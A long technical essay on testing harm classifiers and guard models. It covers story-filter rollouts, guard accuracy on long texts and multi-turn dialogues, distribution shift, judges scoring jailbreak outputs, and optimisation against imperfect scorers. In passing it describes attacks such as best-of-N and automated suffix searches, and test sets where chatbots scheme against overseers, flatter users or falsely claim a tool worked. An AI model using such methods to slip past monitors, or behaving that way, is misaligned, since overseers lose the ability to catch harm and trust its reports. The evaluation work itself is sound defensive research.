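The drift could also go the other way, because the filter removes only what the classifier recognises. Hints, euphemisms and implied deaths can pass, and once one is in the window, the generator is more likely to write another. The windows could gradually fill with the kind of text the classifier judges worst, without any single sentence counting as an injury. If the classifier rejects every blow but accepts a raised sword, a fight can also stay unresolved for many sentences, keeping the story at the point where most proposals are harmful.

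Ziegler's expectation seems more likely to be right for most openings. But a few stories that stay violent could produce most of the failures, so the average amount of violence is not enough to settle the question.

### The comparison with imitation learning

Researchers who train programs to copy human experts have studied a similar problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses steering a car in a racing game as one example. The training data cover only situations that the expert got into. If the program makes a steering error, the car may end up at the edge of the track, where the expert never drove, and the program is then likely to make more errors.

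They cite Ross and Bagnell's earlier proof that a program that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε errors, on average, over T steps. The program has T chances to make a first error, each with probability ε, and that error can cause errors in up to T steps. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a 100-step run could average as many as one error, compared with one error per hundred runs if the rate stayed constant.

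Their remedy, called DAgger, is to let the trained program drive, have the expert label the situations it gets into, add these to the training data and train again. The number of errors then grows only in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from the program's mistakes within a few steps. Similarly, a developer who wants a harm classifier to work on long stories should collect labelled windows from stories that the filtered generator wrote. After retraining, the filter accepts different sentences and the stories change, so the next test needs new rollouts.

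The quadratic bound doesn't carry over if a single injury makes the whole story a failure. The extra factor of T comes from errors after the first, which no longer matter. The chance of a failed story is at most the sum of the h_t.

In another respect, the story filter has a weaker guarantee than an imitating program. Until its first error, an imitating program has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar situations, and the chance of any error in T steps is at most Tε. The story filter's contexts start to change at the first step even if the classifier makes no mistakes, because the generator doesn't write like the human authors. Multiplying the filter's one-step failure rate by T therefore gives an estimate of the chance of any failure in T steps, not an upper limit.

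### Dead ends and quality

A rollout can also stop because the classifier rejects every completion. In the quality test of 5,000 prompts, Ziegler and colleagues found some prompts for which the filter accepted none of 100 completions. The last column of the table assumes that a rollout is equally likely to stop this way at every sentence.

| Training data | Dead ends in 5,000 prompts | 100-sentence stories that would halt |
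|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 8% |
| Plus handwritten texts | 3 | 6% |
| Plus paraphrases | 9 | 16% |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 13 | 23% |

A rate that hardly matters in a one-sentence output could therefore be a serious problem in a longer one. The four classifiers had nearly the same one-step quality and failure rate, but the two trained on the most adversarial text had more dead ends. The counts are small, so chance may explain part of the difference.

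The assumption of equal risk is doubtful here too. Most of the dead-end prompts in the study's appendix describe an injury or lead up to one. In one, a minotaur charges at the narrator, and in another, lightning strikes a character's torso. Others are medical, such as an encyclopaedia-like passage on irregular heartbeats, and one ends as a fisherman feels a tug on his hook. Dead ends should become rare after the first few sentences if stories grow calmer, but more common if stories stay on the brink of violence.

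Testers should not simply discard the halted stories, because they are probably among the riskiest, and the remaining stories would make the filter look safer than it is. It is better to treat halting as an outcome in its own right. Let d_t be the probability that a story halts at step t, and let h_t now refer only to stories that have neither failed nor halted. The share of stories that contain harm is then

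Σ h_t ∏(1 − h_s − d_s),

where the sum runs over all steps t and the product over the steps s before t.

A product could avoid most dead ends by deleting the last sentence and generating another. The system would then sample more sentences in a dangerous passage, so the test has to delete and retry in the same way.

Filtering may also make long stories worse in ways that the one-sentence comparisons could not detect. Ziegler told Filan that looking only one sentence ahead was perhaps "easy mode" compared with writing a whole story, and the published study says the loss of quality might be larger for longer stories. For example, a story could lose its conflict even if each filtered sentence is as good as its unfiltered alternative. To measure this, a team can generate two stories from each opening, one with the filter and one without, and ask people which complete story they prefer.

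### Guard models on long texts

A developer can avoid the narrow window by giving the classifier the whole story so far, but current guard models tend to miss more harm as texts get longer. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful and harmless samples inside neutral Wikipedia text to make inputs of up to about 32,000 words. The average miss rate across 13 guard models rose from 24% at about 250 words to 75% at the full length. The table shows the miss rates of four of these models.

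| Guard model | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 16% | 18% | 19% | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, whole-output version | 12% | 15% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 62% | 74% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% | 78% | 93% | 100% |

(The Qwen3Guard figures count a "controversial" verdict as a rejection.)

A story of 100 sentences might have 1,500 to 2,000 words. At that length, the first two guards had lost little accuracy, but the other two had lost a great deal. To find the cause, Chen and colleagues also filled the long texts with repeated copies of the harmful sample. The average miss rate then rose only from 15% to 33%, so most of the decline came from dilution by harmless text, not from length itself. When they replaced the Wikipedia text with real chatbot conversations, the six guards they tested showed a similar decline.

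For a guard that reads the whole story, h_t can therefore rise even if the content never changes, and F is no longer the same at every step. Splitting the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagging it if any chunk was judged harmful restored much of the accuracy, raising the average F1 of six guards on the main benchmark from 65 to 82 when the chunk size was chosen to suit the length. But the harmful passages in these tests were unrelated to the surrounding text. In a real rollout, harm usually develops out of the preceding sentences, which may make it easier or harder to recognise.

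Chunks and short windows can also miss harm that is spread over several steps. *AgentHazard* (2026) divides harmful tasks for AI agents into steps that look innocent on their own. Given only the first step, no guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps together, the best model, Llama Guard 3, flagged 27%. These texts were instructions to an agent, not generated outputs.

Guards also differ in how well they handle conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares small guards on human-written dialogues using AUROC, the probability that a guard scores a random harmful dialogue higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. Qwen3Guard reached 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695. The researchers did not use an existing set of generated conversations for their main comparison because conversation length confounded the results.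 Anyone comparing harmful and harmless rollouts should check for this too, since a guard could score well just by responding to length.

### Failures over many turns

Studies of chatbot conversations provide the best recent data on how failure rates change from step to step. They test the chatbot without a separate filter, and a user adds new text at every turn, so the results are only a rough guide to the story filter.

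In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play AI companions in 1,300 settings. Another model played the user and pressed for a specific kind of harmful behaviour, such as manipulation. The average share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.8% at one turn to 19.7% at three, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven.

A constant rate of 9.8% per turn would have made about half of the seven-turn dialogues unsafe. This is higher than the actual share, partly because the first turn of a long dialogue was safer than a one-turn dialogue. Liao and colleagues report when the unsafe seven-turn dialogues first failed, so we can estimate the rate at each stage.

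| Turn | First failures, as a share of all dialogues | Chance of failure per turn, if safe until then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Only 4.6% failed at the first turn, about half the rate in one-turn dialogues, probably because the simulated user pressed harder when it could send only one message. So a one-step test can get even h_1 wrong if its prompts differ from the openings of longer outputs.

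The rate in the last turns may be lower because more of the remaining dialogues came from the stronger models, rather than because the conversations became safer. At seven turns, 58% of the dialogues with Qwen3-32B were unsafe, compared with only 5% of those with GPT-5.6 Luna, and many dialogues with the weaker models had already failed by turn 6. Plotting each model separately removes this effect, though differences between the settings can still cause a similar one. The effect would be small for the story filter because so few stories fail.

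A forecast from one-turn tests was too high in *CompanionSafe*, but a similar forecast would have been too low in *TAF-MED*, a medical benchmark by Jamil and Schmitt (2026). The benchmark has 500 three-turn scripts in which a user with serious symptoms announces a plan to treat themselves and asks for medication advice. Across eight models, 26.4% of the first replies gave unsafe guidance. If each of the three replies independently had that chance of being unsafe, 60% of the conversations would have contained an unsafe reply, but 71.6% did.

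Most of the additional failures came at the first follow-up question. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 54% became unsafe at the second turn, and 17% of the rest did at the third. Another 495 conversations went from an unsafe second reply to a safe third one. Judging only the final reply would have given a failure rate of 53.1% and missed many conversations in which the user had already received dangerous advice.

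Jamil and Schmitt ranked the models by how often their first reply was unsafe, then by how often an initially safe conversation later failed. The two rankings ordered 4 of the 28 pairs of models differently. A developer choosing between two filters for long stories could likewise pick the worse one by relying on a one-step test.

### Running the test

A team should start the rollouts from the kind of openings users supply and follow the product's rules for the window, retry limit and dead ends. It also helps to run the unfiltered generator from the same openings. The filter is causing the stories to become calmer if only the filtered ones do, but the generator is the cause if both sets do.

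The log should contain the window at every step, every proposed sentence with its score, and the number of draws. Rejected sentences are worth keeping because they show how much harm the generator was proposing at that point. A rising number of rejections can be a sign of a dangerous passage long before the classifier misses anything.

Labellers should read each story from the beginning and mark the first sentence at which harm has occurred. Judging the windows separately can give different answers. Suppose a character breaks an arm in the second sentence and winces at the splint in the eighth. The window around the eighth sentence seems to introduce a new injury, but a reader of the whole story already knows about it. Separate windows can also miss harm, for example when a character drinks from a cup ten sentences before another mentions poisoning the wine, and no window contains both facts.

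The failure rate at each step is the number of stories that first fail there, divided by the number still running and harmless. When failures are rare, the team will have to combine steps into groups. Multiplying the estimated chances of getting past each step gives the Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard tool in medical statistics. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses it for dialogues of up to ten turns and counts the first reply below a set safety score as the failure. The method assumes that stories that stop early would have faced the same risk as the others, so it is unsuitable when many stories reach dead ends.

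*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a regression that estimates how the chance of an event at each step depends on the experimental conditions. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) models a chatbot's first wrong answer under repeated pressure from its earlier turns. For a story filter, the regression could include both the step and the amount of violence in the window. If the step no longer predicts failure once violence is included, the drift in violence probably explains the change in the failure rate.

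Labelling whole stories turns up few failures per hour, so a team may also want to test selected steps directly. For example, it can collect the windows from step 50, have the generator write new completions for them, and estimate the filtered failure rate as in an ordinary one-step test. This gives h_50, except for any harm that can't be seen in a single window.

To measure drift, the team should mix late windows with original prompts and have people rate them for violence without knowing which are which. The rejection rate at each step is easier to measure because it needs no labels. But a falling rate could mean either that the stories have become calmer or that they have filled with hints the classifier doesn't recognise. The classifier's own scores can't distinguish these cases, so people have to read at least a sample of the late windows.

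## Testing between ordinary use and attack

A test on ordinary outputs measures a classifier's average error rates on prompts and completions collected from the product at a particular time. In an attack test, people or programs search for texts the classifier gets wrong, so the result depends on how hard they search. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful texts in ordinary use, and attackers get past it in 60% of their attempts. The developer can't use either figure to predict the classifier's error rate after a hospital starts using the product or a new model replaces the current one. The texts will differ from those the team collected, but nobody will have chosen them to fool the classifier.

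### Changing one thing at a time

A team can fill this gap with a series of tests that start near ordinary use and move towards attack. Each test changes one part of the test distribution, p(x)π(y|x), and keeps the rest fixed. The classifier, its threshold, its instructions and the labelling rules stay the same throughout.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Subject, language or type of user | Generator and settings |
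| New sampling settings | Temperature or length limit, for example | Prompts and generator |
| Updated generator | Version of the same model | Prompts and settings |
| Different generator | Model family or developer | Prompts and settings |
| Outputs under attack | How the requests are put to the generator | Underlying requests, deployed generator and settings |

Repeating the ordinary test first, with a fresh sample from the same sources, shows how much the error rates vary by chance. A later change no larger than the difference between the two results means little.

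A developer who doesn't yet have the next version of the generator can test the classifier on text from the current and previous versions. The difference in error rates is a rough guide to how much they will change at the next update. Moving to a different family of generators can have a larger effect, as the wide range of scores in the comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests. Eiras and colleagues found that even a change of style can affect error rates.

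For the attack test, the team puts the same harmful requests to the deployed generator directly and through the attack, then labels both sets of outputs. If the two sets used different requests, a higher miss rate under attack might only mean that the subjects were harder. (Rollouts are another intermediate test, in which the filter itself changes the later prompts.)

The tests are ordered roughly from small changes to large ones, but error rates may not rise in that order. Two changes together can also have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, so a team that expects a new model and new users at the same time should test them together as well.

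### When new prompts are also harder

New prompts often differ from old ones in ways besides their novelty. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study, often placing a harmful request in a business or research setting. All the prompts were user inputs, but the same difficulty arises with generated outputs.

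All nine guards in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts, partly because about 93% of those prompts were harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones. A guard that accepts almost everything will score worse on the new set even if it treats both sets alike. The last column below shows how much accuracy would fall from this difference alone, calculated from each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts.

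| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall in points | Fall expected from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 |

(The study's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts. The calculation assumes 800 harmful and 500 harmless public prompts, which fits the stated total of 1,445.)

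The mix explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3's fall but hardly any of Qwen3Guard's. The published figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones.

Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were also much subtler than the public ones. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database, and a guard that accepts this question is not obviously wrong. The public prompt beside it is a request for a script that hijacks computers. To find out whether novelty or subtlety causes the misses, a team would need new prompts that are as blunt as the old ones.

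Granite Guardian had the smallest fall, which Young takes as a sign that it generalises best, but it classified only half of the harmful prompts correctly. In a separate error analysis, it accepted 12.5% of the harmful prompts as safe, so many of its other errors were probably cases where it gave no readable verdict. Young found that it sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Testers should count unreadable verdicts separately, because they are misses only if the product passes the text when it gets no verdict.

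The instruction template also affects a classifier's accuracy. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates, a larger difference than many of the shifts a team might want to measure.

### Measuring the size of a shift

Labels are expensive, so a team may want to measure how much the texts have changed and label only the sets that have changed a lot. The easiest way is to run the classifier on the old and new texts and compare histograms of the scores. Liu and colleagues found that several guards give most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, so the scores pile up near 0 and 1. Converting each score s to log-odds, ln[s/(1 − s)], spreads them out again. For example, scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 become 4.6 and 9.2.

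A histogram can only show changes that affect the classifier's scores. If the classifier gives low scores to a new kind of harm, the histogram may hardly change, even though this is the harm the team most needs to notice.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a reference language model. If the model gives token t the probability r_t, given everything before it, the perplexity of a text of T tokens is

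exp[−(1/T) Σ ln r_t].

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is averaged over the whole text, a few unlikely tokens have little effect on it, even if they contain all the harm. In a text of 200 tokens with a perplexity of 10, replacing five tokens with ones that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity only to about 12.

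The third method is to train a model to tell the old texts from the new ones and test it on texts held back from training. An accuracy of 50% on equal numbers of each means it can't tell them apart. This method has a useful link to the error rates. If even the best possible model could reach an accuracy of only A on the harmful texts from the two sets, the classifier's miss rates on those sets could differ by at most

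2A − 1.

With an accuracy of 55%, for example, the miss rates would be within 10 points of each other. But a trained model may be less accurate than the best possible one, so a result near 50% is reassuring only if the model was strong and had enough training texts.

The limit on the miss rate also applies only if the comparison uses harmful texts alone. Suppose 2.4% of each set is harmful, the harmless texts follow the same distribution in both, and the harmful texts in one set have nothing in common with those in the other. The best possible model would correctly identify which set a text came from only 51.2% of the time, because nearly all the texts are harmless, even though the miss rate could have risen from 0% to 100%.

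Large shifts can also be unimportant. If the new generator starts every answer with a heading, a model could separate the two sets perfectly, even though the heading doesn't affect the classifier. All three measures help the team decide where to look first, but the team still has to label some texts from the sets that appear unchanged.

### Failures missing from the training data

Testing a commercial guard on an unfamiliar kind of harm is difficult because outsiders rarely know what its developers trained it on. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guards. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and seven test sets of failures excluded from the training set.

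Three of the test sets use ordinary prompts and change only the responses, in which the chatbot plots against its overseers, flatters the user to an extreme degree or tries to control the user's behaviour. The other four change the prompts as well. Feng and colleagues set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data. They then tried adding outlier detectors, which estimate how unusual a text is rather than how harmful it is.

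One detector used perplexity. Another used the Mahalanobis distance, which shows how far the guard's internal numbers for a conversation are from their usual values,

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where z is the list of internal numbers, μ is their average over the safe training conversations, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how the numbers usually vary together. The researchers added the detectors' scores to the guard's score, with a weight that did not reduce its accuracy on familiar harm. The table gives the share of harmful conversations that a guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught.

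| Test set | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims that a tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that the detectors raised the average from 38.8% to 45.7%, but these averages include familiar harm. The average over the seven unseen failures alone rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The guard's miss rate was about 9% on familiar harm and ranged from 17% to 100% on the rest.

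The near-zero results partly reflect how harm was defined. The guard was trained to recognise harmful intent in conversation, and a program with a security flaw may not resemble that. A developer with a written policy on insecure code would have included examples in the training data. But the results are still a reason to worry about failures that nobody has thought to write into the policy.

More varied training data helped with some failures. The researchers trained a guard on the original data and six of the seven unseen sets, then tested it on the seventh. Guards trained this way caught 81.6% of the scheming conversations, up from 37.1%, but still only 1.9% of the insecure code.

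The benchmark also shows that the size of a shift is only weakly related to the loss of accuracy. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. With the Mahalanobis detector added, the system flagged 98.4% of them, so by that measure they were far from the training data. The guard alone flagged none, so its false alarm rate had not risen. This doesn't prove that the guard works in Swahili, since the test contained no harmful Swahili texts and a guard that understood nothing might also accept everything. By contrast, the guard missed almost all of the false claims about tools, even though only a few tokens in each conversation were unusual. Because there were so few, adding perplexity did not help the guard catch them.

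If 1% of a deployed product's harmless traffic were in Swahili, the detector's overall false alarm rate would roughly double, from 1% to about 2%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the detector reduced the share of such conversations it flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, but a developer has to discover each such group of users before correcting for it. Sending unusual texts to a reviewer is therefore safer than blocking them automatically.

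Feng and colleagues argue that a small guard with detectors can outperform one 20 times larger. This was true of their Qwen2.5 models, where the averages, again including familiar harm, were 36.7% for the small guard and 36.0% for the larger one. But among the Gemma 2 models, the smallest guard with both detectors averaged 34.8%, less than the 40.4% for the largest guard without them.

### Outputs produced under attack

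Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested whether judges can recognise harm in outputs produced under attack. They took 100 of the 400 harmful requests (called "behaviours") in HarmBench's test set and put them to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

The team obtained outputs in five ways. First, they asked directly and sampled repeatedly. Second, they used best-of-N, making many attempts with small random changes to the wording and keeping the output a judge considered most harmful. Third, they had another language model rewrite the request after each failure. The last two methods used automated searches for text to add to the request, one of them guided by a judge's scores.

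A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. They rated each one from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, so partial compliance was enough. Instructions could count as harmful even if they wouldn't work. The team labelled 2,370 outputs itself and paid for labels on another 4,272. The paid labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and the team agreed with 95% of the 90 labels it checked.

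Schwinn and colleagues tested four judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 outputs, selected so that each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a figure caption, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and generator. On answers to direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. These answers were among the hardest to classify when they came from the Llama model and considerably easier when they came from this Gemma model, so no single ranking of attacks by difficulty would be right for both generators.

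A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because JailJudge's AUROC on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. At 0.48, it gave harmless outputs slightly higher scores than harmful ones on average.

Combining the judges didn't help much either. Their averaged scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings. The team also calculated an agreement score for each output,

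1 + u log₂ u + (1 − u) log₂(1 − u),

where u is the share of judges that call the output harmful and 0 log₂ 0 counts as 0. The score is 1 when all four judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. On several behaviours, the judges were nearly unanimous and still usually wrong. Even without shared mistakes, a vote would have gained little: three independent judges with an accuracy of 57% would reach only about 60% by majority vote.

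### What the coin-flip result describes

Schwinn and colleagues tested judges only on outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so their conclusion that judges do only slightly better than chance in adversarial safety evaluations is too broad. Most failed attacks end in an obvious refusal, which almost any judge can classify. Filtering with StrongREJECT removed most of these easy cases, leaving harmful outputs mixed with harmless ones that look harmful.

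Some of the study's numbers also need correcting. The list of contributions gives 6,442 labels, but the abstract gives 6,642, which is the sum of the two batches. The text describes 1,437 outputs as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%). The percentages must be the wrong way round, because the counts fit the study's remark that there were fewer outputs at higher ratings. Nearly four in five of the labelled outputs that StrongREJECT flagged were therefore harmless.

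This selection can lower a judge's accuracy. Suppose an attack test produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them harmful, and a second judge tends to mislabel the same harmless texts as harmful as the first judge does.

| | Flagged by the first judge | Accepted by the first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 450 | 50 |
| Harmful outputs the second judge rejects | 405 | 20 |
| Harmless outputs | 1,600 | 7,900 |
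| Harmless outputs the second judge rejects | 1,280 | 79 |

The second judge is 55% accurate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts from the flagged column, and 85% accurate on equal numbers from the whole pool. The lower figure measures only how well the second judge can check the first judge's alarms.

Other tests of HarmBench's classifier give much higher figures. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tests it on the 596 human-labelled responses in HarmBench's validation set, some of which no judge had flagged. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares judges with three experts on 200 responses to jailbreak prompts.

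| Test of HarmBench's classifier | Accuracy or agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Gao, validation set | 90.1% |
| *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, jailbreak responses | 78.3% |
| Schwinn and colleagues, flagged answers to direct requests, 27B Gemma | 58% |
| Schwinn and colleagues, flagged answers to direct requests, Llama 3.1 8B | 45% |

Balancing the classes can't explain the difference, because about 45% of Gao's texts were harmful too. Selection by StrongREJECT probably explains much of it. The newer generators and the broad definition of harm may explain some of the rest. Gao's figure also makes the classifier look better than it is, because HarmBench's developers had used the same responses to validate it.

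The audit still shows that when one judge flags an output, a second judge's agreement is weak evidence that the output is harmful. People need to read a sample of the flagged outputs before anyone reports them as successful attacks.

The selection also affects the study's finding that human ratings did not rise as the automated searches progressed. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that most refusals from the early stages had been filtered out, so the early outputs that remained were already fairly harmful. The lack of a rise therefore may not mean that the searches were only exploiting the judge.

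The team also offers a set of 41 behaviours on which the judges averaged 70%. Researchers can measure attacks more reliably with this set, but it leaves out the harms that are hardest to judge. The 70% is probably somewhat too high, because the team used the same labels to choose the behaviours and to score the judges.

### Correcting the attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Researchers usually count a request as a success if a judge flags any of the outputs, so even a very low false alarm rate can seriously inflate the success rate when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge had a false alarm rate of 0.01% and the attempts were independent, 10,000 attempts would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests that never got a harmful answer.

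Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. A reported rate of 90% with a precision of 20% becomes 18%. An attack with a reported rate of 40% and a precision of 70% then ranks higher, at 28%. In one of their comparisons, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

The corrected rate estimates how often the first flagged output is truly harmful, but a determined attacker would continue past the first. If 22% of flagged outputs are harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 53% for three flagged outputs and 92% for ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request. False alarms on the same request often have the same cause, so this calculation probably overstates the chance,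 and people should label the outputs instead.

Precision also doesn't account for harm that the judge missed, so, as Gao points out, correcting for precision cannot fix a high miss rate. His data show how large the remaining error can be. The table uses them to give the share of the 596 responses that each judge called harmful.

| Judge | Share flagged | After precision correction | Share harmful according to people |
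|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 52.9% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a short instruction | 8.4% | 7.9% | 45.3% |

The correction works well for HarmBench's classifier, which missed only 2.6% of the harmful responses. The general-purpose model missed 82.6%, and the correction moved its estimate slightly further from the truth. A full correction is

share harmful = share flagged × precision / (1 − miss rate),

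but a team can't calculate the miss rate from flagged texts alone.

### Labelling texts the judge accepted

Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged outputs because most of the others were refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. They therefore did not measure how many harmful outputs the judges missed. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged outputs were harmful, 10,000 attempts at one request would produce about ten undetected harmful answers.

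A random sample of the accepted texts is enough to estimate how many of them are harmful. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of ways to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, describes such a check. People labelled 500 responses without knowing the judge's verdict. The judge had flagged 226 of them, 43 wrongly, and accepted 274, of which 3 were harmful. The study gives the false negative rate as 3 in 500, but it should be calculated over the 186 harmful responses, which makes it 3 in 186, or 1.6%.

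Even 1.6% may greatly understate the miss rate for the full set of outputs, because the sample was stratified, meaning the researchers drew it from separate groups. Suppose the groups were the flagged and accepted responses, and the judge accepted 95% of all responses but only 55% of those in the sample. Of every 100 outputs, about 1.0 would then be harmful but accepted and about 4.0 harmful and flagged, giving a miss rate of about 20%. To avoid this error, the team should record how many texts each group contained before sampling and weight the labels accordingly.

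## Testing on texts selected or written against the classifier

A classifier's scores determine which texts a filter lets through to the user, and they can also serve as a training signal for the generator. In both cases, the harmful texts that remain are the ones the classifier scored too low, so its error rates on ordinary samples no longer apply to the remaining texts.

Ordinary samples contain very few harmful texts that the classifier passes. The baseline classifier that Ziegler and colleagues built for the story filter missed 2 injuries in 100,033 snippets, so the unfiltered generator produces about one harmful text that passes in every 50,000 completions. A labeller who read only the accepted completions, at one every ten seconds, would need about 100 hours to find one.

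Selection can make these texts much more common. If s(x, y) is the classifier's score, selection by score changes the distribution of completions from π(y|x) to

π(y|x)g(s(x, y)) / Z(x),

where g is the weight that the selection gives to each score and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a filter, g is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. A system that draws n completions and keeps the one with the lowest score also favours low scores, and can make a given text up to n times as likely. Harmful and harmless texts with the same score get the same weight, so the result depends on how many of the lowest-scored texts are really harmless.

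Suppose a generator's outputs fall into four groups. The last is a small group of odd texts that the classifier scores lowest, although some are harmful.

| Classifier's score | Share of outputs | Harmful share within the group |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3% | 80% |
| Middle | 22% | 1% |
| Low | 74.9% | 0.01% |
| Lowest | 0.1% | 5% |

About 2.6% of the raw outputs are harmful. A filter that rejects the high and middle groups reduces this to about 0.02%. Keeping only the lowest-scored of 10 completions gives a harmful rate of 0.06%, but the rate rises to 0.5% with 100 completions and 3.2% with 1,000, which is worse than no selection. The average score keeps falling as the number of completions grows, so a developer who looked only at the scores would think the system was getting safer.

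### Toxicity scores after filtering

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tried three ways of making a language model less toxic, then compared Perspective's scores for its output with human ratings. They removed toxic documents from the training data, filtered the model's outputs, and adjusted its internal activations during generation to steer it away from toxic text. The model, built at DeepMind, had 1.4 billion parameters, so its toxicity rates are of historical interest only.

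For 44% of harmless prompts, the unmodified generator produced at least one text in 25 attempts that Perspective classified as toxic. Filtering the outputs reduced this share to 5%, and combining the filter with the most heavily filtered training data reduced it to 1%.

At least three people then rated each of 300 texts per system. The researchers included extra high-scoring texts, which had become rare, and corrected the averages for this. On average, the human ratings improved along with Perspective's scores, so the methods reduced toxicity. But among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap grew as the filtering got stronger. After the strongest filtering, most of these texts were false alarms.

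Some of this follows from prevalence, since precision falls when few toxic texts are left. Selection probably added to the effect. Welbl and colleagues filtered the outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective would not be scoring texts it had selected, but both were trained on labelled online comments and may have made some of the same mistakes. They also used Perspective to filter the training data. Comparing how often Perspective flagged harmless texts before and after filtering would show how much of the change was due to prevalence.

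The false alarms were spread unevenly. Of the texts that scored above 0.5 after the strongest filtering of the training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay". When the team used tweets as prompts, Perspective flagged text as toxic after 22% of tweets in African-American English and 14% of tweets in white-aligned English, but people rated the two sets of text about equally toxic. The human test had only 100 texts per group and used a different measure, so it could have missed a small difference. Still, these results suggest that further optimising Perspective's score might mostly remove harmless text about, or by, particular groups.

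### Optimising against an imperfect scorer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a scorer can be trusted as selection gets stronger. They studied reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, and called its scores the gold scores. They then trained smaller reward models on the labels and optimised a generator against the smaller models.

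They tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

To describe the curves, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score was

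d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was

d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each scorer. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, where its predictions were still accurate.

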